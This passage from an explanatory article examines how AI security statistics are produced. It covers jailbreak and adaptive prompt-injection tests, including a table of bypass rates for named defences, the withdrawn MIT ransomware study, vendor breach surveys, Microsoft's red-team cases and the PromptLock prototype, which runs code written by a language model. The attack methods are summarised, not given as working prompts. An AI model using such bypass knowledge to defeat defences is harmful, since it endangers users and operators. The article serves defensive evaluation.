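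Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models". That was true of OpenAI's o1-preview, where 26 per cent of attacks succeeded, but the rates for the remaining models ranged from 36 to 96 per cent, according to SecurityWeek. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* reported that the highest rate was for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On 50 requests, 96 per cent is 48 successful attacks, compared with 50 for R1, a difference that could easily be luck.

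The test is still good evidence that R1's refusals were easy to defeat. Because Cisco chose the requests at random, 50 successes out of 50 suggest that the same program would have succeeded on at least about 94 per cent of the whole HarmBench collection. The assessment cost less than $50, so an attacker would not have needed much money.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, might have damaged the model's safety, but this explanation has much weaker support. Testing it would require comparing R1 with the same model before that training. The only other reasoning model in the test, o1-preview, had the lowest attack success rate.

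Cisco, which sells a guardrail product, also used the result to recommend third-party guardrails. The test included no guardrails, so it provides no evidence of how much they would have helped.

### What tests of newer models found

NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, later published tests of an updated R1 that support Cisco's main finding. With a common jailbreak, the model responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for US reference models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own computers, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the figures don't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's own service. CAISI is a US agency comparing Chinese products with American ones, but it used a different method from Cisco's and reached much the same conclusion.

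DeepSeek seems to have changed little since. *Security Stress Test*, by the research group FAR.AI, reports success rates of 98 to 100 per cent against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every dangerous domain tested. A public jailbreak for the previous model worked unchanged on the new one.

GLM-5.2, from another Chinese developer, did better. CAISI found that it refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits but had no openly malicious purpose. A low attack success rate on openly malicious requests may therefore overstate how well a model prevents misuse.

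Cisco now runs much larger tests. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, sent 2,006 single-message attacks to each of 15 closed models and also attacked them over longer conversations, in which the attacker could respond to refusals. The two tests ranked the models very differently:

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
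| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The Nova result is odd because an attacker with several messages can always start with the best single one, so longer conversations should not make the same goals harder to reach. The two tests probably differ in their goals or their counting as well as in length, so the gap between the columns does not isolate the effect of conversation. The stated margins of error for conversations are also probably too narrow, because Conley and Chang count each attack separately even though conversations averaged nearly five attacks each.

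They interpret their numbers more carefully than Cisco did in 2025. They chose the prompts partly for their effectiveness, and warn readers not to treat the rates as estimates of real-world prevalence. They also note that they tested models without the filters and instructions a finished product would have.

### Fixed lists and adaptive attacks

Many guardrail tests use a fixed list of known attacks. The maker of a guardrail can train it on the same list, or on similar attacks, and the guardrail will then do well on the test even if it can't stop new ones. A real attacker who gets blocked will try something else. An adaptive attack imitates this by adjusting to the defence it faces.

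CAISI measured the difference on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best models at resisting a standard set of prompt injections. The strongest attack in that set succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this model and tested them on tasks they had not used during development. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

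*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the largest demonstration. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with Schulhoff, the critic of AI security sales quoted earlier. They used automated methods that learned from failed attempts, and also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

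Most of the defences' developers had reported success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's had reported 2 per cent on a standard benchmark, for example, and Data Sentinel's had reported missing almost no attacks. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues ran the benchmark's fixed attacks themselves and saw rates as low as 1 per cent. Their adaptive attacks did far better:

| Defence | Approach | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
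| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a specially tuned instruction | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist attacks | 96% |
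| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check on incoming text | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The human competitors collectively beat every challenge they faced. The team compared them with an automated attack on a subset of scenarios, where the humans succeeded in all of them and the automated attack in 69 per cent. The human rate counts the whole group's successes, and hundreds of people get many more tries than one.

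The results are hard to dismiss as an attack on competitors, because Google sells Model Armor and Schulhoff himself had written up Prompt Sandwiching in 2024. The team also checked the successes by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the judge. But they warn against using the percentages to rank the defences, because the benchmarks differed. In their automated attacks on the filters, the team also had access to each filter's confidence that it had found an attack, which an outsider attacking a finished product might not have.

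Follow-up work has found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which proposes its own defence, reports that the strongest fixed attack on each of several defences succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8 per cent. Those figures are for one small model, and on another the gap was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign again looked good against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues achieved much higher rates, perhaps because their attackers were stronger.

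*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the attacker's strength matters. The Google DeepMind researchers used teams of AI agents to try to make a model take an action its user had not requested, in 100 scenarios. When weaker Gemini models attacked, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 tries in at least 99 per cent of scenarios. When a copy of Gemini 4 Argon attacked, the defender resisted 150 tries in 87 per cent of scenarios and the full budget of up to 320 tries in 66 per cent. The attack success rate against the same model was therefore about 0, 13 or 34 per cent, depending on which model attacked and how many tries it had.

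None of the three rates applies to a finished Google product, because the researchers had switched off the defences outside the model. Most of the unrequested actions were harmless in themselves, and a model might be less likely to comply with an obviously dangerous request.

### What it is worth to slow attackers down

Guardrail makers can reply that few attackers have the time, skill and computing power of Nasr's team. The team chose not to study how hard each defence was to break, and it conceded that filters can block unsophisticated attacks and are useful as part of a broader defence.

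Some evidence supports the reply. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks of up to 500 rounds aimed at extracting protected information. The strongest defences that relied on a model's own judgement failed after 247 to 277 rounds. Filtering the model's output prevented any leak in 15,000 attacks. However, checking output for protected information is a much narrower task than recognising every harmful instruction.

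How much a delay helps depends on whether anyone notices the failed attempts. A customer who needs 250 messages to break the bank's chatbot might lose access after 20. Someone who plans to send a malicious email to a stranger's AI assistant can practise on their own account with the same product, then send the victim only the version that works. That attacker has to find a working attack only once and can reuse it until somebody fixes the weakness. Nasr and colleagues also object to relying on delay, arguing that a test should measure a defence's own strength rather than the attacker's limits, and that a defence which takes a few days of computing time to break is far less secure than good encryption.

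A vendor who wants to defend a guardrail on these grounds should publish how many tries, hours or dollars it takes to break it. A buyer can't work that out from a claim that the guardrail "blocks 99 per cent of attacks".

### Public competitions and government tests

Public competitions address part of the problem by inviting strangers to adapt their attacks to current models. The testing firm Gray Swan held one in late 2025 with government institutes and AI developers, offering $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make an agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply.

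Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2 per cent of attempts. They could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 submissions succeeded. At least one attack succeeded against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, which made it harder to single out one developer. In most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, so the results did not depend entirely on grading by a language model. But participants chose their own targets, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Participants also saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a criminal would often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore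 call their rates an upper bound for this kind of attack rather than an estimate of how often attacks happen. A more determined group of attackers might still exceed those rates.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had models in the competition and staff who helped write the paper, and Gray Swan sells red teaming. CAISI and its British counterpart took part and receive the full data, which makes selective reporting less likely. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold.

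Once developers have seen the winning attacks, those attacks become another fixed list. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks reused from Gray Swan's competition now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Gray Swan has responded by repeating the competition, which had run six times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has also started a public bug bounty for attacks on agent software in use.

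Other public exercises are better at widening the range of goals than at measuring success. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three, including one with NIST that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. Participants tried, for instance, to get harmful food advice from a meal planner. Another, in Singapore, looked for bias that a developer's own testers might easily miss, across nine countries and their languages.

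Government testers have no product to sell, and they can keep their attacks secret so that developers can't train on them. For GLM-5.2, CAISI reported fixed and adaptive attacks separately. It picked the best of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and tested it on another, and none of the 31 fully hijacked the model. Adaptive attacks could fully hijack it, although they needed more tries than against other open models. The adaptive test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack, and outsiders can't repeat either test because the benchmark is private.

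### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. First, the rates must describe comparable quantities, which rules out comparing a result from one try with one from 392 tries. Second, each test must measure its quantity accurately, with goals that represent the harm in question and a judge whose errors do not favour one side. They recommend that testers define in advance what counts as success, which goals matter and what the attacker can do.

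A reader could easily misinterpret the attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, which were 0.5 per cent in Gray Swan's competition, 2.2 per cent in Cisco's single-message test and 11.2 per cent in its multi-message test. The first figure is for strangers hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, and the other two are for users attacking the model directly. A competitor could accurately quote the highest figure, and Anthropic could accurately quote the lowest.

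## How vendor statistics about AI attacks are compiled

Unlike a red-team tester, who knows how many attacks they made, anyone counting criminal attacks that used AI must first find the attacks and then work out which ones involved AI, usually without seeing the attacker's computer. A phishing email, which tricks people into giving up a password or opening a malicious file, can look much the same whether a chatbot or a person wrote it.

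*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, put AI's share of ransomware attacks at 80.83 per cent. Ransomware is malicious software that typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the paper's four authors work at Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (CAMS), a research consortium at MIT's business school. The other two work at Safe Security, which sells AI software for estimating cyber risk.

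### Rebuilding the 80 per cent

Siegel and colleagues describe no search for signs of AI in individual attacks. They labelled eight ransomware groups "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by those groups:

815 + 548 + 314 + 189 + 155 + 93 + 84 + 74 = 2,272

2,272 ÷ 2,811 = 80.83 per cent

A police force could use the same method to attribute most burglaries to drones. It would identify the gangs that own a drone and count every burglary they commit, whether or not they used a drone.

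The paper's own data make it possible to check both the labels and the total:

| Group | Attacks in 2023 | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-enabled | Source cited for the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LockBit | 1,151 | 815 | Yes | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 117 | 548 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Play | 344 | 340 | No | – |
| Akira | 250 | 314 | Yes | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
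| Medusa | 145 | 199 | No | – |
| Black Basta | 223 | 189 | Yes | US government advisory |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 346 | 155 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 102 | 93 | Yes | Darktrace post on stopping Cactus |
| DragonForce | 39 | 84 | Yes | Halcyon page on one attack |
| FunkSec | 34 | 74 | Yes | Check Point report on a group "powered by AI" |
| Total | 2,751 | 2,811 | | |

Siegel and colleagues describe the 2,811 attacks as the recorded incidents of 2023 and 2024. But 2,811 is exactly the number of attacks by these ten groups in 2024 alone, so the denominator seems to leave out every other ransomware group. They also write that the top ten groups account for almost 80 per cent of all ransomware attacks. If that is right, the eight labelled groups carried out only about 65 per cent of the total.

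The paper also lists all ten groups, including Play and Medusa, as the "top 10 AI-associated" ransomware actors. If Siegel and colleagues had applied that label consistently, they would have attributed 100 per cent of the attacks to AI.

The same method gives 82.2 per cent for 2023 (2,262 of 2,751), slightly more than for 2024. By the paper's own numbers, AI's share of ransomware fell during a period in which the paper describes a surge. Both percentages depend on how active the labelled groups were, and would have changed in the same way if none of those groups had ever used AI, so neither measures the use of AI.

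### How much depends on the labels

If Siegel and colleagues had not labelled LockBit "AI-enabled", the share would have been 51.8 per cent. If they had labelled only FunkSec that way, the share would have been 2.6 per cent. Readers therefore need to know what evidence supports each label, but Siegel and colleagues don't define "AI-enabled" or explain how they decided which groups qualified.

The MIT-linked report on AI-powered ransomware cites advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, for four of its eight groups. Gooding reports that none of these advisories mention AI (*Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, 2025). Those four groups account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks that the report counts as AI-powered, or three-quarters.

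The source for Akira is a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". Siegel and colleagues used this forecast to classify 314 attacks from 2024. The titles of the sources for Cactus and DragonForce do not mention AI. Only the title of the source for FunkSec describes the group as already using AI, and even its publisher, the security company Check Point, called FunkSec an "alleged" top group.

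The 2.6 per cent figure for FunkSec is no better an estimate of how common AI use was. FunkSec may have carried out some attacks without AI, and other groups may have used AI undetected. The gap between 2.6 and 80.8 per cent shows how little the data narrow down the answer.

Siegel and colleagues also describe what AI supposedly does for ransomware groups, but ordinary software or a patient criminal could do many of the things they list. They credit AI models with timing LockBit's attacks for nights, weekends and holidays. They list Emotet and Ryuk under AI-powered ransomware because of "AI-like features" such as guessing weak passwords. They even give WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

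### How the claim grew as it spread

Siegel and colleagues wrote in the body of the paper that 80.83 per cent of attacks were "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". This could be true even if each group had used AI only once, for a minor task such as translating a ransom note. But their executive summary says that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", and the paper's subtitle calls the attacks "AI-Driven". Most readers would take this wording to mean AI played a central part in each attack.

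The researchers' own institution chose the stronger version of the claim. In *Newsletter #59* (2025), CAMS told members that researchers had been able to "determine" that 80 per cent of ransomware attacks "are now powered by AI". MIT Sloan then published an article headlined "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*.

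Trade press coverage followed in September. Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) reported that adversaries had used AI "80.8% of the time in their attacks". TechRadar's headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, implied that someone had checked the remaining attacks and found no AI.

In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and that attackers no longer relied on manual orchestration. He also gave 189 as the number of attacks by ALPHV. In the text and year-by-year table of Siegel and colleagues' paper, that is the number for Black Basta, but another table swaps the two groups. Sivesind had evidently looked at the detailed figures, or copied from someone who had, and still repeated the stronger claim.

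The MIT paper by Siegel and colleagues had already changed another vendor's statistic in a similar way. It said that "AI-generated phishing emails" had increased by over 1,000 per cent since 2022, citing a 2023 report from SlashNext, an email security company. SlashNext's press release announced a 1,265 per cent increase in phishing emails in general since the launch of ChatGPT, and offered generative AI as the explanation. The paper presented the figure as if SlashNext had counted only AI-generated emails. This made the claim stronger, although rounding the number down made it look more cautious.

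Both changes are easy to miss because the percentage stays nearly the same. Someone checking a vendor statistic should therefore compare the words that follow the percentage at each step. "Attacks by groups that use AI", "attacks that use AI" and "attacks that AI carries out" could have very different totals.

### The objections and the withdrawal

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, criticized the paper in October 2025, about six months after it became public. He called it "absolutely ridiculous" and objected that it described, without evidence, almost every major ransomware group as using AI. He said he monitored many of those groups and the description was untrue. He pointed out that one of the paper's examples, Emotet, had not existed for many years, and said another, REvil, had operated before the boom in generative AI.

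Hutchins, the researcher known for stopping WannaCry, made similar objections on LinkedIn. By his reading of the method, a group counted as using AI if it was known to use AI "for anything in any capacity", and the paper never explained how this was known. He had personally tracked many of the groups and said they did not use AI. Some had stopped operating before 2023, and one before the first GPT model.

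The point about defunct groups discredits the paper's examples but does not directly affect the 80.83 per cent figure, because the paper records attacks by all eight labelled groups in 2024. The missing evidence for the labels undermines the figure much more. Beaumont and Hutchins are less convincing when they say that particular groups did not use AI at all. Investigators can examine a group's malware and ransom notes, but they may be unable to tell whether a member used a chatbot to polish an email. The critics' experience makes 80 per cent very hard to believe, but it does not establish that the true figure was zero.

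Critics also asked who stood to gain. Safe Security sells products that address the problem the paper describes, and the paper cites the company's own website when it recommends AI-driven risk assessment. According to Gooding, CAMS is a consortium whose corporate members pay to take part. Techzine reported that two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration. Beaumont had first described this as a technical advisory board, whose members would normally advise the company but not run it. Either role would be worth disclosing beside the figure. Gooding's employer, Socket, is also a security vendor, but readers can check her main criticism in the government advisories.

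MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October. It replaced the paper with a note saying it was being "updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). TechRadar reported that several outlets had cited the paper but did not mention that it had also done so.

Siegel told reporters that he and his colleagues were working as fast as possible on an updated version. He said the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. The second point is hard to reconcile with a paper that had reported the share of ransomware attacks involving AI to two decimal places.

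MIT Sloan also changed the headline of its article and removed the statistic. The new version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, has an editor's note about the removal. The article still recommends the paper's three kinds of AI-related defence, which had seemed urgent because of the statistic.

No revised paper seems to have appeared by mid-2026. CAMS's *Newsletter #61* (2025), which covers the quarter of the withdrawal, mentions neither the withdrawal nor a revision. *Newsletter #63* (2026), which covers the second quarter of 2026, lists many new papers and talks by CAMS researchers, including Siegel and Zeijlemaker, but no new version of the withdrawn paper.

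Other work at CAMS shows what a sounder count might involve. The newsletter that omitted the withdrawal describes a study by two other CAMS researchers, who analysed more than 70 documented AI-related cyber incidents from 2023 to 2025. They were not trying to count every such incident, so their total is not an alternative to 2,272, but each case was individually documented. In January 2026, CAMS and two partners won a €700,000 grant for a project that will use large malware databases to distinguish AI-driven threats from conventional ones, according to CAMS's *Newsletter #62* (2026). The 2025 paper would have needed a way to make that distinction before it could report a percentage.

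*Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes criminals using AI to gain leverage over their victims, with the extortion group FulcrumSec as a leading example. This is evidence that some ransomware groups use AI, but it doesn't show how common the practice is.

### What surveys of breaches can measure

Vendors often survey companies about attacks instead of examining the attacks themselves. In a CrowdStrike survey of 1,100 security leaders in 2025, 38 per cent ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern, according to Gooding. The threat analyst Harlan Carvey objected that such surveys measure perception. A security chief who had read in September that AI powered 80 per cent of ransomware might well name AI-enabled ransomware as a top concern in the next survey, and a vendor could then cite that answer as further evidence of the threat.

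Surveys of actual breaches should be more informative. IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report, based on research by the Ponemon Institute, is among the best known. For the 2025 edition, Ponemon studied 600 organisations that had data breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. Thirteen per cent reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of those said they lacked proper access controls for AI.

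Every organisation in IBM's study had already suffered a breach, so the 13 per cent that had an AI breach cannot be used to estimate how common AI breaches are among organisations in general. That 13 per cent is only about 78 organisations, and the 97 per cent of them that lacked controls is about 76. The 97 per cent figure also does not show that missing controls caused the breaches. To test that, IBM would need to know how many similar organisations without an AI breach also lacked controls. If that share were also 97 per cent, the controls would have made no visible difference.

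Vendor statistics also depend on how the vendor defines a breach. IBM counts events that put confidential records at risk. That definition could include a bank chatbot revealing a customer's balance but would exclude one promising a refund against the bank's rules, even if the refund cost more.

IBM's report also found that attackers had used AI in 16 per cent of the breaches, mostly for phishing and impersonating people with deepfakes. A victim may recognise a faked video call, but will often have to guess whether AI helped write an email. The 16 per cent could therefore be too low, if victims miss AI-written messages, or too high, if they attribute well-written human messages to AI.

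IBM warns in its methods section that its sampling is not scientific and that margins of error cannot be applied to the results. A buyer who sees "97 per cent" on a vendor's slide is unlikely to see that warning.

### How one answer can become billions of dollars

Surveys that ask about money have a further weakness, which Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research described in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). To estimate national losses, a survey firm typically calculates the average loss among respondents and multiplies it by the population. Each respondent's answer therefore gets multiplied too:

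contribution to the estimate = claimed loss × (population ÷ number of respondents)

In a survey of 1,000 people from a population of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people. If one respondent makes an unverified claim of losing $50,000, that adds $10 billion to the national estimate, and a claim of $7,500 adds $1.5 billion.

A single mistaken answer can distort a survey's estimate of total losses far more than it can distort an opinion poll. In a poll, each person has one vote, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Reported losses have no upper limit but cannot fall below zero. If someone who lost $500 types $50,000 by mistake, the estimate rises by $49,500 times the multiplier used to scale the sample up to the population, whereas underreporting the same loss can lower the estimate by at most $500 times that multiplier.

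Real losses are also very uneven, with most people losing nothing and a few losing a great deal. Even a representative sample of the population can therefore give a poor estimate of losses, because it may include none of the biggest victims or one too many. Florêncio and Herley found evidence that in most of the cybercrime surveys they examined, one or two answers could supply most of the estimate.

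This problem should be worse for AI breaches, because few respondents have had one. Suppose 78 organisations report the cost of an AI breach. Seventy-seven report $4 million and one reports $100 million. That one answer raises the average to $5.2 million, 31 per cent more than the typical cost. If the survey firm then breaks the 78 down by industry, the organisation that reported $100 million might be one of six in its group, and the group average would be $20 million.

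IBM limits the effect of extreme answers by leaving very large breaches out of its main averages. It also has Ponemon's researchers add up the costs of separate activities, such as investigating the breach and notifying customers, instead of relying on one overall guess. Other vendors could publish the median next to the average, the number of answers behind each figure, and the result without the largest answer, which would show whether the conclusion depends on one company.

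### What vendors can count well

Vendors hold data that nobody else has. Firms that investigate break-ins see a victim's logs and can often establish how the intruder got in. Gooding notes that incident data from two such firms, Mandiant and Sophos, point to stolen credentials and poor authentication as the main ways in. The firms' clients may differ from victims who never hire an investigator, but the investigators at least examined each case.

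A firm that investigates break-ins can be particularly informative about changes in its own caseload. Suppose it investigates 200 break-ins a year and finds clear traces of AI tools in four cases one year and 20 the next. The rise from 2 to 10 per cent is good evidence of a change among its clients, provided that the firm looked equally hard in both years and served similar clients. If its staff only started looking for AI tools in the second year, that may explain the rise. Even with consistent methods, the firm could not conclude that 10 per cent of all break-ins involved AI.

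In the data behind the 80 per cent claim, RansomHub's attacks rose from 117 in 2023 to 548 in 2024, while LockBit's fell from 1,151 to 815. If Siegel and colleagues recorded attacks the same way in both years, these figures could support a modest but useful finding about which groups were growing. That finding would hold whether or not either group used AI.

A vendor's count of blocked attacks can rise even when attackers' behavior hasn't changed. Suppose a guardrail product blocked one million prompts last year and three million this year, while the vendor's customers grew from 100 to 300. The vendor might announce that attacks had tripled, although the number of blocked prompts per customer stayed the same. A stricter filter would also block more prompts, including harmless ones. To show a real trend, the vendor could follow the same customers through both years, run the same version of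 the filter on both years' traffic, and have people check a random sample of the blocked prompts.

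## What published case studies show and what they leave out

Unlike a vendor statistic, which has a denominator even if it is the wrong one, a case study usually has none, because the firm chooses one case to publish and readers never see the others.

Suppose two testing firms each complete 200 engagements in a year. The first finds serious flaws in 10 engagements, and the second finds them in 100. If each firm publishes its five most striking findings, readers see five alarming stories from each, even though the second firm found serious flaws ten times as often.

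Collecting more stories of this kind doesn't show how common serious flaws are. Someone who collects the top five from each of 40 firms has 200 stories but still can't tell whether serious flaws turn up in 5 per cent of engagements or 50 per cent. The stories do prove that each of these failures can happen.

Case studies would be much more informative if firms chose them at random. If each firm picked five of its 200 engagements at random and published the results, the first firm would have a 77 per cent chance of picking none with a serious flaw, and the second firm only a 3 per cent chance. Firms presumably don't do this because uneventful engagements make poor advertising. An easier remedy is to state above the five case studies how many engagements found a serious flaw, such as "10 of 200 engagements".

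Drama is only one of the criteria for publishing a case study. The client normally has to agree to publication, the flaw should already be fixed, and outsiders have to be able to understand the case in a few paragraphs. Flaws that nobody could fix or explain are therefore also likely to be left out.

### Microsoft's 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of the team that attacks Microsoft's own AI products. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The paper presents eight lessons from this work and describes five cases.

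The researchers chose five varied cases to show that their standard form for describing an attack (who attacks, how, through what weakness and with what result) fits many kinds of problem. The cases represent at most about 6 per cent of the operations, and none of the write-ups names the product.

| Case | What the team did | What the paper reports | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image jailbreak | Wrote malicious instructions on a picture and sent it to a model | The model usually refused typed requests but often obeyed the picture | The number of tries and refusals |
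| Automated scam | Jailbroke a model and connected it to speech software | How the system fits together | Whether it could fool anyone |
| User in distress | Held conversations as, for example, a bereaved or suicidal user | The scenarios and the method | How the chatbot replied |
| Gender bias | Had an image generator draw each prompt 50 times, and labelled the results by hand | Four sample images | The counts |
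| Video application | Exploited an outdated component with a malicious video file | The flaw and the fix | How long the flaw had been there |

The video case is the most useful to other companies. Bullwinkel and colleagues name the outdated component, FFmpeg, and the type of flaw, so anyone who runs a similar service can check for the same problem. The video case is also the only one of the five with a reported fix. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the internal network.

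The gender bias case is more frustrating because the team had counted the results for fifty images per prompt, but readers get four pictures instead of the counts. Fifty images per prompt is enough for a rough estimate. If 45 of 50 pictures of "a boss" had shown a man, for instance, the true rate for that prompt would probably lie between 79 and 96 per cent.

Six of the eight lessons are advice, which doesn't depend on knowing how many cases were examined. Bullwinkel and colleagues tell other red teams to start from what a system can do and where people use it, to distinguish red teaming from standard safety benchmarks, to automate for coverage while keeping human judgement, to look for old security flaws as well as new ones, and to expect the work never to end. The other two are claims about how often something happens, and the evidence for them is thinner.

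Bullwinkel and colleagues say that simple attacks often work as well as mathematical ones that use a model's internals. They support this with their own experience, though they give no tally from their own operations, and with other researchers' study of 100 web pages suspected of fooling a phishing detector. The makers of those pages had used tricks such as stretching a logo. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that harms such as offensive or biased output are "pervasive". They report seeing these harms more often as AI spread into more products, but over the same years they also built better tools for finding them and devoted more of their work to looking. The rise in findings could come from the spread of AI or from the increased searching.

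The paper includes two charts of the team's operations, which show what kinds of product it tested and how often it looked for safety or security problems. It doesn't report how many operations uncovered a serious flaw, how severe the findings were, how many Microsoft fixed, or whether any delayed a launch. The red team only identifies problems and leaves the repairs to product teams, which may explain part of the gap, though Microsoft as a whole must know much of this. The paper is a good manual for other red teams. The "100" in its title makes it sound like a survey, but it gives no failure rate, so it can't support claims about how often AI products fail.

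### PromptLock, the ransomware from a university

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Its researchers found the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for dozens of antivirus programs to scan.

PromptLock replaces much of the usual malicious code with written instructions for a language model. It sends these instructions to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and runs the short scripts the model writes in response. The scripts list the victim's files, pick out valuable ones, and copy or encrypt them. If a script fails, PromptLock sends the error back to the model for another attempt. Because the model writes slightly different code each time, antivirus software has less to recognise.

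ESET had observed seven files and what they could do, but it had not seen anyone use them. It said so in its original post, which described PromptLock as a proof of concept or unfinished work. The company's press release made stronger claims, calling the discovery a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate and adding that "the threat it represents is very real". The post also said that a function for destroying files appeared not to exist yet, while the press release said it was "already embedded in the code" but inactive "for now".

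The prompts included a bitcoin address reportedly linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of bitcoin. A ransom paid there would have earned the attacker nothing, which suggested that no criminal was behind the prompts.

PromptLock turned out to be the work of researchers at New York University (NYU). Md Raz, a doctoral student and the lead author of the team's paper, told CyberScoop that his team had uploaded the program to VirusTotal during final testing (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*). iTnews reported that the upload was not clearly marked as academic and that the prototype did not function outside the laboratory (*Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*).

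Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*, claim to automate the whole ransomware attack, but their definition of an attack omits several stages. The prototype starts on a computer that the attacker has already infected, so the study does not cover how the attacker gets in. It also excludes gaining extra privileges, hiding from security software, spreading to other machines, and negotiating and collecting the ransom. The experiment usefully shows that a freely available model can handle several steps in the middle of an attack, but this is considerably less than a working criminal operation.

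ESET deserves credit for publishing the hashes of all seven files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so anyone with the same file can confirm the match. Outsiders could therefore check that PromptLock existed and examine what it did, but they could not learn from the hashes who wrote it or why.

ESET updated its post on 3 September, a week after the press release, to acknowledge the NYU study. The company said that its findings "remain valid" because the files were still the first known AI-powered ransomware. That claim is defensible if a laboratory prototype counts as ransomware. Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" and said that the story was widely covered because the malware appeared to be in the wild.

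ESET repeated the claim more widely than the correction. In December, it wrote in the foreword to its report on the second half of 2025 that AI-powered malware had "moved from theory to reality" with PromptLock. The report mentions the NYU origin two pages later, in the chapter on AI threats. The press release and the web page introducing the report both repeat the claim without mentioning NYU.

Attackers were using AI-powered malware by the end of 2025, as claimed, but PromptLock was the wrong example. The same chapter describes two better ones, PromptSteal and QuietVault. Both query language models while running, and attackers have used both against real victims.

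### Anthropic's espionage report

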